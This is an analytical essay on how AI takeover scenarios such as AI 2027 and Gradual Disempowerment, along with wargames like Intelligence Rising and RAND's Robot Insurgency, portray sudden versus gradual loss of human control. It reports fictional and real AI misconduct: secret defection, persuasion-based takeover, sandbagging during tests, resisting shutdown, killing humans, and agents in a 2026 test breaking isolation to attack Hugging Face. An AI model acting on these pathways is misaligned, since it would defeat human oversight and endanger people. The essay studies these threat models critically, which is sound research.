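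Several incentives favour replacing people with AI. Companies that keep close human oversight lose business to faster ones with less. Investors favour AI because a company can copy it far more cheaply than it can train a person. Employers must follow labour laws and pay taxes on human workers, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the replacement.

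Losses in one area then weaken people in others. Companies that profit from AI can spend money to shape laws and public opinion, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. In the most severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", and describe disempowered humans as unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Readers can look for that condition, but it is hard to say when it would be met. Suppose that labour's share of income falls steadily from 60% to zero over 20 years, and that people can no longer reverse the process once the share drops below some critical level. The point of no return comes after 10 years if that level is 30%, and after nearly 17 if it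 is 10%.

An author who does not know the critical level would therefore be right to leave a gap of almost seven years. If the same fall took only two years, the gap would shrink to eight months. A vague date is easier to excuse in a slow scenario than in a fast one, but even then the author can describe a recovery attempt that fails but would have worked earlier.

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios, including those in *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's paper, leave out meaningful opposition. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared about a year and a half earlier, already gives a partial answer. People may notice the problem but fail to organise, because each institution they could use to resist is under pressure from the others. This explains why resistance might be weak, but not when it could no longer succeed.

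Retellings of gradual scenarios can also reintroduce a single turning point. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of small disruptions that lasts "until a critical event triggers a catastrophe", though it also stresses that no single defining event causes this kind of risk. Its flowchart of gradual disempowerment goes from widespread use of AI to lost jobs, and then to people who cannot afford to survive. A reader who saw only the flowchart could miss the milder version, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence.

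### The seven accounts side by side

The table dates the point of no return where the story allows it, and otherwise gives the condition that marks it. A dash means the table leaves that question open.

| Account | First defection | Point of no return | Visible climax | AI systems in power | How clear is the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | September 2027, in secret | About the end of December 2027 | Killing of most humans in mid-2030 | Two, then one joint successor | Stated to the month |
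| Clymer | In secret, while the AI pretends to cooperate | — | War and disease | One | — |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | First night, in secret | Probably the pandemic | Pandemic, then the remaking of Earth | One, in many copies | Left to the reader in SuperSummary's account |
| Veld's scenario | September 2027, in secret | About the end of 2028 | Drone strike and nuclear threats in December 2027 | Three, then one joint enforcer | Implied by the end of the AIs' "acute risk" |
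| *What failure looks like*, first part | None needed | When AI systems defeat large attempts at repair | None needed | Many | A condition without a date |
| *What failure looks like*, second part | Possible early failures, then many systems together | When society cannot recover from a joint failure | A cascade of failures, or an order that nobody obeys | Many | A condition without a date |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | None needed | When people cannot command resources or influence outcomes | None needed | Many | A condition |

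All four stories with a sequence of events begin with a secret defection, rather than an AI that behaves perfectly until one open attack wins everything. At least three of them spread the loss of control and its consequences over a year or more. The second part of *What failure looks like* comes closest to a single decisive moment, though Christiano wrote it as a more realistic alternative to the usual image of a sudden takeover.

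Some of the stories are also easier to test than others for the first suspected error, which is presenting a gradual rise in c(t) as a sudden break. Veld gives a probability of success for one month, and *AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which the same AI fails. For the accounts of drift, a reader has to imagine what would have happened if people had tried to take back control five years earlier.

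The first part of *What failure looks like* is a weaker example of the second suspected error, hiding a real threshold in vague decline, than its reputation suggests. It includes a threshold, in the sentence about failed attempts at repair, but gives it no date or scene of its own. A reader who remembers stories by their scenes could easily forget it.

### How the accounts compare with researchers' beliefs

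Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported the views of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, out of 135 whom they had contacted in August 2020. The researchers assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and estimated the probability of different kinds:

- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically, as in the second part of Christiano's essay.
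- AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence, as in the first part.
- AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median estimate for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The averages were higher, at 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for the rest. On average, researchers gave about two thirds of the first three scenarios' combined probability to the two with a sudden break and about one third to drift.

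That ratio is only a rough guide to how sudden researchers expected a takeover to be. Clarke and colleagues didn't count a case as drift if either of the two sudden scenarios also happened, so a long decline that ended in mass defection would count as sudden. On the other hand, people had to lose only "some influence" for a case to count as drift, which is a lower bar than a takeover. The survey also gave two scenarios for sudden breaks and one for drift, which could raise the total for sudden breaks through the unpacking effect.

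The researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The middle half of the answers for a single hostile AI ran from 5% to 20%. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In reply to a reader, Clarke reported only weak correlations between people's probabilities for different scenarios, so there was little sign of one camp expecting sudden takeovers and another expecting drift.

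In 2021, the published literature overrepresented one kind of sudden takeover compared with what researchers in the field believed. Clarke and colleagues noted that the scenario of a single hostile AI had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, although researchers considered it about as likely as each of them. Most of the "other scenarios" that people described had no public write-up, even though this category had the highest median probability.

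A taste for drama is one possible explanation, but writers had also had more time to develop the scenario of a single hostile AI. Almost all of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey report. 69% of the researchers had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI since they entered the field. Some of them may have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first.

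The researchers answered the survey more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and five of the seven accounts in the table came out after ChatGPT. The survey therefore cannot show whether the people who wrote the 2025 and 2026 accounts described what they and their colleagues believed.

### Why a hand-picked set cannot show how common the errors are

Five of the seven accounts involve AI systems that defect. The seven are not a random sample of published scenarios, since all of them are well known or closely connected to something well known. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all published scenarios with a defection would be about 29% to 96%.

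The scenarios are also not independent. Christiano wrote two of them. Veld started from the plot of *AI 2027* and had help from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it. Veld was surprised that the new story ended so much like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In both, the AIs build a joint system called Consensus-1, an idea Veld borrowed from *AI 2027*. Veld had tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and could not tell whether the similarity reflected something real or a lack of imagination. Because Veld's story was based on *AI 2027*, the agreement between them adds little evidence beyond what one scenario would provide.

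The seven accounts leave out many other published scenarios. LessWrong's page *AI Risk Concrete Stories* lists nearly 50 posts, though some are commentary or other items that are not scenarios. Clymer's is the only one of the seven on the list, and it has the most votes, with 426. "Gradual takeoff, fast failure" has 15, and "Brainstorming: Slow Takeoff" has 3. To estimate how often authors invent or hide a break, a researcher would have to draw scenarios at random from a much larger list that includes little-read ones, and find out what each author expected before writing.

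## Authors' accounts of their choices and their record so far

A gap between a scenario and what its author expected would be evidence of bias, so authors' accounts of their choices are useful. The team behind *AI 2027* has said a lot about how it chose its plot. Its statements are most believable when they are unflattering. For example, Eli Lifland had little to gain by admitting in a 2026 interview that the story probably contains too few surprises. Claims that make the team look careful deserve more doubt. Some of the accounts also depend on memory. When the interviewer asked why the scenario has two endings, Lifland had to try to remember the main reasons.

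### How the team wrote it

According to a note on the *AI 2027* website, the team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it all and did it again. They say their goal was predictive accuracy and that they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending". They finished the race ending first, in which humans lose control. They later added the other branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

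Writing a scenario forwards protects against the bias of an author who starts with a coup and arranges everything else to make it possible. But the protection was weaker on the team's second attempt, because they knew where the first had led. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote most of a first draft in early 2024, over a year before publication, and that many of its features survived.

The order of writing also affects how to interpret the committee's 6–4 vote, the most conspicuous turning point in the published story. The authors added the fork only after finishing a version with one ending. That version may already have included the vote, but readers would not have seen how a different result would have changed the story.

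Lifland says the team wrote the second ending to work out what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it. He adds that they worried a single ending would make them seem too confident, and thought two would appeal to more people. Kokotajlo gave a more practical reason in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare. With unlimited time they would have shown a whole range of futures, but they had time for only two, which they split from one branch point. Readers who conclude from this structure that the future depends on one vote may be overinterpreting a choice made for lack of time.

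The team also tried to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months was not enough to solve alignment, but they gave up because they could not make the international politics realistic. Partly for that reason, the developers in the hopeful ending they published succeed within a few months. Lifland says that people in that story could not have been very confident of success.

### Where drama could have come in

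Scott Alexander's contribution is the clearest case of writing for an audience. The website credits him with "the fun parts of the story" and the other authors with the boring parts. Lifland says that Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them much more engaging, but spent far less time on the project than the others. Neither account mentions Alexander moving a defection or making the loss of control more abrupt, but only the earlier drafts could show whether he did.

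Agent-4, the misaligned AI in the story, stays at its developer and shapes its successor instead of escaping. The authors thought this made more sense for the AI, though it made the story less dramatic. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, remarked that people often expect a misaligned AI to escape. Lifland credits the idea of staying to Kokotajlo, who had argued for it for some time. An escaped AI would have much less computing power, because the leading companies control most of the chips, and people would unite against it if they noticed. An AI that stays can come to make its company's strategic decisions and then the government's.

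The killing in 2030, the most dramatic event in the story, has less support in the authors' beliefs. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and says that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thinks it would take very little for such an AI to keep people alive. The killing is therefore roughly as likely as not, even if everything before it comes true.

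Filan also asked why the AIs wait more than two years after gaining control before they kill people. Lifland said the AIs want to be self-sufficient first, but added, "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing." The length of the gap is thus a loose guess. This is also slight evidence that the plot was not built around its climax, since an author with that aim would probably have thought harder about its timing.

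### The cost of changing a finished plot

The story has only one leading American company, OpenBrain, because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began in early 2024, and they assumed it would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they were near publication, but Lifland says they kept the single leader because a big change has "ripple effects throughout the whole scenario". He now expects a close race and thinks the team could have foreseen one if they had guessed that computing power would not be very concentrated.

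Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as human experts at nearly all mental work, was 2027 when the project started. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was around 2031. The team also left the scenario's timing mostly unchanged, because moving the takeoff by a year or making it twice as slow would have taken a lot of rewriting.

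A date that is too early only moves the turning point, but a single leading company makes it sharper, because one AI can then win alone. Filan suggested that with three equally strong companies, a misaligned AI might have influence with only a third of the government. Lifland was unsure, because the government might come to trust one company more than the others.

Lifland's account suggests that the story has a single leader because the authors began with a reasonable guess and then found it too much work to change. A critic who saw only the finished story could easily blame a taste for simple plots instead. The story is biased either way, but if Lifland's account is right, the remedy is a format that is easier to revise, rather than more resistance to drama.

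The team disclosed the gap in dates, though not prominently at first. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note near the top of the page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland says readers focused on the exact year more than the team expected, partly because of the title.

### Beliefs the authors started with

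When Filan asked how the team had decided that the AIs would be misaligned, Lifland replied that this was probably the team's median view from the start, and that "it's kind of hard to change your view". The team had numerical models for how fast AI would improve, but nothing similar for whether alignment would work. They listed the goals an AI might develop and chose one. Lifland recalls giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

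Authors who expect misalignment, and who think that misaligned AI would probably win, can arrive at a takeover by writing one likely step after another. This helps in interpreting their claim that they were not aiming at an ending, since the ending then follows from what they already believed. Studying storytelling cannot show whether those beliefs are right, because that is a question about AI.

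Authors' choices also depend on what they think is worth studying. Lifland's median estimate of the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is about two years, but he gives roughly a 20% chance that it takes more than ten. He says slow takeoffs are in some cases harder to analyse, and feel less pressing because people could deal with them later. If authors all reason this way, they will write mostly about fast takeoffs, even if they consider slow ones quite likely.

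Writing a scenario can also change what its author believes. Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues about exercises in which people spent a couple of hours writing out the next few decades of AI. Several noticed that they had described rapid near-term advances followed by an unexplained 15-year gap before superintelligence, and decided that their forecasts had been too slow. Kokotajlo attributes this to vague expectations that did not fit together. He may well be right, but the unpacking effect could also have made an early arrival seem more likely.

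Authors' beliefs may shift to fit the story they are writing, which makes it harder to detect bias by comparing the two. The *AI 2027* team provides mixed evidence. During the project, Lifland's median for AGI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031, closer to the story, which he attributes partly to his work on the timelines forecast. Kokotajlo's median moved a year further from the story.

### "Unrealistically smooth"

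Max Harms, who largely agrees with *AI 2027*, makes the best-known complaint that it is too tidy. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Harms calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and compares it to a building plan that lists each step but leaves no time for things to go wrong. Over 30 months, a superpower might start a war, a government might impose heavy tariffs on chips, or a crucial chief executive might turn out to be a criminal. Some surprises could speed AI up, but Harms thinks others could slow it down by much more.

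The most likely year for humans to lose control can come well before the median year. Suppose there is a 30% chance that nothing causes a delay and humans lose control in 2027, and the other 70% is spread evenly over the seven years from 2028 to 2034. Then 2027 is three times as likely as any other year, but the chance that humans have lost control only reaches 50% at the end of 2029. With odds like these, an author who picks the most likely year will usually be too early.

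Lifland has since conceded much of this. He says that the team tried to avoid a story in which nothing strange happens, but probably should have included more "crazy things". He adds that each one would give critics an easy target, since any particular surprise is improbable. Pressure from the audience here favours a calmer story, because authors who want experts to take them seriously have a reason to leave out the wars and scandals that a novelist would include.

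Harms's complaint about smoothness is about accidents along the way, not about how suddenly humans lose control. In the world Harms considers most likely, humans mostly lose control in 2028, and of the two endings, Harms finds only the race ending realistic. Harms does object to sharp breaks elsewhere in the plot. One section of *AI 2027* is titled "China Wakes Up", but Harms doubts that societies wake up this way and writes, "Behind most cascades is a gradual shift." Even the release of ChatGPT persuaded most people only that AI was probably important.

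Harms also considers it "very wrong" to give one company a lead of three months or more. Researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, and spies steal secrets, all of which help rivals catch up. The scenario had argued that the gaps would widen once the best AI systems sped up their owners' research. That could still happen, but Lifland's later view of the race is closer to Harms's.

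Finally, Harms expects more defections before the decisive one. In Harms's version, by August 2027 several AI agents have tried to escape from their data centres, lied to their operators or fallen into traps set by researchers, and hardly anyone except alignment researchers cares. The story would then have several small breaks instead of a single one, though it might still end the same way.

### When one scenario crowds out the others

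*AI 2027* describes how its story was written. Wulfsohn (2018) describes how one scenario affected his own thinking in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, an essay on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The "god scenario" is the sudden arrival of a superintelligent machine with complete power over humanity. If asked, Wulfsohn would have given this a probability well below 50%, but it dominated his thinking, and slower or less dramatic futures "felt much less real".

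Wulfsohn says he found the scenario compelling partly because he liked science fiction, valued intelligence highly, and first came across the idea in a very engaging blog post. His work had also made him used to worrying about unlikely but serious threats, and famous people were worried about this one. He found it less compelling once his research required him to think concretely about other futures. Conversations with colleagues helped, as did mainstream articles, even ones he mostly disagreed with.

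The essay suggests that a vivid story can distort someone's work without distorting their forecasts. Wulfsohn could give a sensible probability when he stopped to think, but the scenario influenced which ideas came to him and what he felt like working on. If many researchers were like this, a survey of their beliefs would look balanced while their publications clustered around one dramatic story. Clarke and colleagues found roughly that pattern in their survey, but could not establish why.

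Wulfsohn's only evidence is his own introspection. He suspects that many people in AI safety have felt the same attraction, but says he has no basis for concluding that it has led the effective altruism community, which includes many of them, into bad decisions. He also sees a benefit, since other people's enthusiasm for the scenario helped draw him into the field. His experience is also that of a reader rather than an author. An author might be captivated in the same way by a story of gradual decline, especially after working on it for a year.

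### Grading the predictions for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of the scenario with what happened, which is a better check than memory. For each quantity, they estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. Growth that took two months in the story therefore took about six in reality, roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the authors had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%,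 less than a fifth of the expected gain.

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and combined the results. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions, which gives more weight to categories with many predictions, produced 75%, but they considered this a worse guide. In July 2026 they reported that new data had raised their preferred figure to about 75%, though they called this analysis preliminary.

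Some of the grades depend heavily on which prediction is used for comparison. For example, progress in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they published, which contained an error.

They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, such as the arrival of AI agents advertised as personal assistants but used by few people. These grades are less informative, because the authors graded themselves and loosely worded predictions are easy to satisfy. For example, they judged a passage about coding agents that take instructions through Slack or Teams to be right in spirit, although they did not think people had used agents that way especially often.

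If the whole story ran at a constant fraction of its original speed from publication onward, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which spans 2027 in the scenario, would shift as follows.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow. After adjusting for this, they estimated in February a takeoff date of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

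None of this tests the turning point. Even on the original schedule, the takeoff had not begun by December 2026. Someone who expected slow drift could have made the same predictions about revenue and test scores in 2025, so their success or failure does not favour either kind of story. A slower pace is also not evidence against a sharp break. At 65% of the story's speed, a rise in c(t), the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed, would take about six weeks instead of one month. The mistaken assumption about a single leading company is more relevant because it did make the break sharper.

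### Where the 2021 story stops

Much of the trust in *AI 2027* rests on the success of Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a year-by-year story that begins in 2022. He wrote one year, assumed it had happened, and then wrote the next. He explained that most stories "are written backwards" from an ending, whereas real events are not arranged to entertain anyone.

The story correctly predicted expensive training runs, controls on chip exports, and AI systems that perform better when given more time to answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander praised its record but listed some misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while the story had placed this in mid-2024, and AI mastered the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than predicted. An expected rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. This last miss shows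 that authors can overestimate gradual decline too, since propaganda was the story's main example of it. In the story, propaganda and censorship have divided the internet into hostile territories by 2026, and Western governments can hardly function.

The published version of *What 2026 looks like* ends in 2026 without a takeover. When Kokotajlo posted it, he said he wanted feedback to help him write 2027 and later years, and that he meant to continue until the story reached an outcome such as extinction or utopia. In a later note under the story, he explained that AI takes over in his draft for 2027, but that he found the takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about and wanted to get the rest online. He never finished the draft.

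The published part describes chatbots, propaganda and a booming stock market, so a reader could reasonably take it for a story of gradual change. Kokotajlo thought that many readers who expected powerful AI to be more than 20 years away had found the story plausible without noticing what was about to happen in it. This comes close to the second suspected error, hiding a real threshold in gradual change, though here it seems to have happened because the scene was hard to write. The story's reputation is also based entirely on the years before the break.

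According to the note, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI in 2021 was around 2029, but the story he wrote forwards reached a takeover in 2027. That is what one would expect from Harms's argument about missing delays. The later story may have reached its ending by careful steps, but Kokotajlo had already drafted a takeover in 2027 some years before he and his co-authors published one set in the same year.

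### A defection that people discovered

In July 2026, AI agents defected, though not in the way most scenarios describe. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied a group of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a test. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. The attack wound down within days and gave the agents no lasting power. An early defection can therefore be collective, discovered and far from decisive, but this incident cannot show whether a later one would also fail. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

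## AI wargames and tabletop exercises

A takeover scenario's author controls all the characters, including those who might have prevented the takeover. Kokotajlo regrets that the AI in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* accepts its shutdown so meekly, and a person playing that AI would probably have resisted. A tabletop exercise, or wargame, is a structured role-play in which different people act for governments, companies or AI systems, and a facilitator decides how the world responds.

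### What other players can add to a plot

Players have their own aims, so they have no reason to make the mistakes that a plot depends on. An author can write that officials overlook an act of sabotage, but someone playing those officials will be looking for it.

Exercises also produce events that nobody planned. In one, all the AI systems were misaligned, yet they refused to build superintelligences because they did not think they could control them. In another, the Western powers' AI was on their side, but they assumed it was not. Whenever they tried to test its abilities, it announced it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them. The AI's player explained afterwards that it had been ensuring a smooth transition. An author planning a decisive defection would probably not have thought of either plot.

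Groups can also play the same opening many times. If a sharp break occurs in most sessions, with different players each time, it is less likely to be one writer's habit. Testing this takes more than a few sessions, because an ending with a 37% chance in each session has about a 5% chance of occurring three times in a row. That calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, which they are not if the same people write the rules and run every game.

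Whether role-play makes forecasts more accurate is a separate question, which researchers have studied in trials.

### One session, step by step

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes an exercise based on *AI 2027*. About a dozen people took part. Adler played the AI, others played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety.

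Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The resulting AI would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity, though it was not malicious.

Play then went in 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months. The AI's capabilities, including its ability to train its successors, grew every round at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. The other players made their characters' choices, and a member of the *AI 2027* team guided the exercise.

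Adler points out that no human player can plan as well as a superintelligence. If the AI's plan fails in the game, a better planner might have succeeded. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI succeed with a plan that is only sketched out, but then the result depends on how powerful the facilitator thinks such an AI would be.

These rulings also have to be quick. One commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay by a game designer, had played in an AI Futures wargame that lasted more than six hours. The commenter wanted accurate responses to the players' creative strategies, but felt the game master only had time for hasty judgments.

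The end of a session can depend on judgment too. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, describes another exercise based on *AI 2027*, held in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI rebelled openly, and the players responded by unplugging all the servers in the world, which took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and in a discussion at the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost.

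The shutdown was the visible climax of this exercise, but the players thought that the point of no return had come during the months when it was incomplete. They did not play out the takeover, but they expected the hidden AI to expand its power by manipulating people, by hacking or by some method they could not foresee. A group less confident in a superintelligence's abilities might have decided that humans had won, since every data centre was shut down and the one remaining AI had only a few computers.

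The players had also switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with the hidden one. So whichever side would really have won, the exercise gave the players a reason to doubt the response that had seemed safest.

### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, runs tabletop exercises. About 25 of them informed the scenario, according to its website.

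The exercises have an advantage over the published story because repeated sessions can cover futures that a single story has to leave out. The *AI 2027* team had to choose a single goal for its misaligned AI. In the exercises, the person playing the AI draws its goals from a distribution that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two.

The organisers choose the probability that the AI has misaligned goals, so the share of sessions that end in takeover is not an independent estimate of the risk. Suppose they set that probability at 80%, and a misaligned AI wins 60% of its games. Then 48% of all sessions end with a misaligned AI in power. If they had set it at 40%, the figure would have been 24%, with the same rules and equally skilful players.

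In two of the exercises, the result depended on which government was worried about AI at the start. In one, the US government was competent and much more alarmed than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, the AIs won easily after starting conditions in which China was the competent and alarmed government and also considered American dominance in AI unacceptable.

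Two sessions cannot show that the starting attitudes caused the difference. If each result were a coin toss, two sessions would still differ half the time. The events during play are more informative. The United States had most of the computing power and could offer China a better deal than losing the race. China had nothing comparable to offer a leading country that did not care about the risk of a takeover, and even partners such as Brazil were too afraid of the United States to support its proposal. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal, and wanted to try again.

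If that explanation is right, the players' options depended mostly on conditions that existed before the first round. Neither session had a moment like the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027*, when one person changing their mind could have saved humanity. A player looking for the turning point in the second exercise might reasonably choose an earlier year, when the United States gained its lead in chips.

The second exercise also had a point of no return that would be easy to miss. The AIs in effect took over by persuasion, when they were very persuasive but not yet superhuman. Every important person had AI advisers, and the AIs exploited each conflict between humans. People under their influence could even rewrite the document setting out how the AIs should behave. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI's ethical limits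 ruled out.

This resembles *AI 2027*, where officials come to rely on Agent-5 before it does anything openly hostile. But the scenario and the exercise are not separate pieces of evidence. The organisation that wrote the scenario also designs the exercises, and in Adler's session it supplied both the facilitator and the pace of AI progress. Early exercises also helped to shape the scenario. The exercise cannot settle whether real AI systems could persuade people to give them power, because its AIs can only be as persuasive as the facilitator and the other players allow.

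The exercises can still test parts of the story that depend on human choices. The race ending of *AI 2027* requires a committee to keep using an AI after its own safety team has caught the AI cheating. If 25 groups of players had faced that decision and 20 had kept using the AI, the committee's choice would look realistic, at least to people who accept the rest of the premises, whereas if 20 had shut it down, the choice would look as if it had been written to serve the plot.

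### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators learned from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. The games were played between September 2020 and July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total.

The players usually form four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team can take two policy actions of any kind, such as a blockade or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. The final level of the chart is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams commit to their choices, some of which are secret, before they know what the others are doing. The facilitator then works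 out the results.

No team plays the AI. When a team builds radically transformative AI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. The AI therefore has no chance to hide its goals, bargain, or try to take over and fail, and a single roll decides whether a takeover happens. The game is much more informative about the human decisions that lead to that roll.

In these games, the technology companies almost always race when research is public. They tell governments that safety is important but often neglect it themselves until the end. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team with radically transformative AI the choice to delay deployment. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about the risks before the game.

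Often more than one team completes its AI system on the final turn. Each of these teams then rolls for safety, and a single unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome. If three systems each have an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is 51%. These close finishes fit Lifland's later view of the race better than the single leading company in *AI 2027* does, though starting the game with two company teams makes a close finish more likely.

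The games also combine slow decline with late crises. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed problems caused by AI or hostile acts between the United States and China. Then a team comes close to radically transformative AI. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacks to stop it. In others, the governments negotiate under time pressure, and even when they reach a deal, players often break it "in the closing minutes", which leads to cyberattacks or war.

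A complete account of an Intelligence Rising game would include both the final attack and the six or eight years of falling stability scores that made it likely. This pattern resembles Kasirzadeh's slow pathway, except that the people who cause the final crisis in the game are afraid of losing a race.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues built some of this pattern into the game's rules. They say they deliberately made companies run ahead of governments unless the governments act early. They also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, partly so that world politics would stay familiar throughout the game, and were dismayed when the faster pace proved more accurate.

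Other rules create thresholds directly. In one version, a team wins if its military, cyber or other power stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, so the third point is decisive by definition. When teams have signed a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it will comply or cheat, and usually at least one cheats. Real governments are also tempted to cheat, but they don't all have to decide at the same moment.

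Gruetzemacher and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of their evidence. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They also compared notes between games, so their impressions are not independent. A fourth author who had not run any of the games led the discussion in which the facilitators combined their answers. But the facilitators filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most of their findings with words like "often" and "usually" rather than counts.

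The players tended to be young, educated and well off, and at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Players with that background make more realistic moves, but they may also have read the same scenarios as the facilitators.

Players did not accept every plot, however, and frequently objected to a future in which one company becomes rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators were unsure whether this reflected a sound understanding of markets or a failure of imagination, and pointed to the East India Company as a precedent for such a company. Whether or not the players were right, someone writing the scenario alone would not have faced their objections.

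### Exercises that begin with the break

Some exercises start with the crisis and skip the events that lead to it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise in the Day After AGI series from the American research organisation RAND. The runs began in spring 2025 and involved 50 players in total, including current and former officials.

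Each run lasts two hours and has two turns. In the first, the players act as senior national security officials after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

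Smith and colleagues wrote both turns in advance, so the loss of control happens whatever the players recommend. They start there because AI's effects are large but hard to predict. They expect American policy to develop mostly in response to crises, and want officials to prepare for them. This is a sensible use of an exercise, but the four runs are not evidence that a real attack would be sudden, because the same sudden attack was written into each of them.

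The design does show that people would need to know who or what caused a break, because the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both. Someone writing such a scene could learn that a sudden attack may be obvious to everyone while its cause remains unclear, perhaps for the whole period in which a response could work.

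The players also thought that the AI might be nearly impossible to stop by the second turn because it had already spread so far. They put most of their hope in steps taken before the crisis, such as backup systems for infrastructure and a plan for shutting down infected machines. In some runs, the facilitator asked them to consider how people could have prevented the crisis. An exercise that opens with a dramatic break can therefore still lead its players to conclude that the decisive period came earlier, but it can't show when that period was, because they never play through it.

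AI companies have held their own rehearsals. The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for a public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that would cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

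The writer Sean Lawson thinks these exercises repeat an old story with a new threat. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) describes the version told in debates about cybersecurity: catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster, unless fear of the scenario makes it act first. News coverage then treats the existence of the scenario as evidence of the threat.

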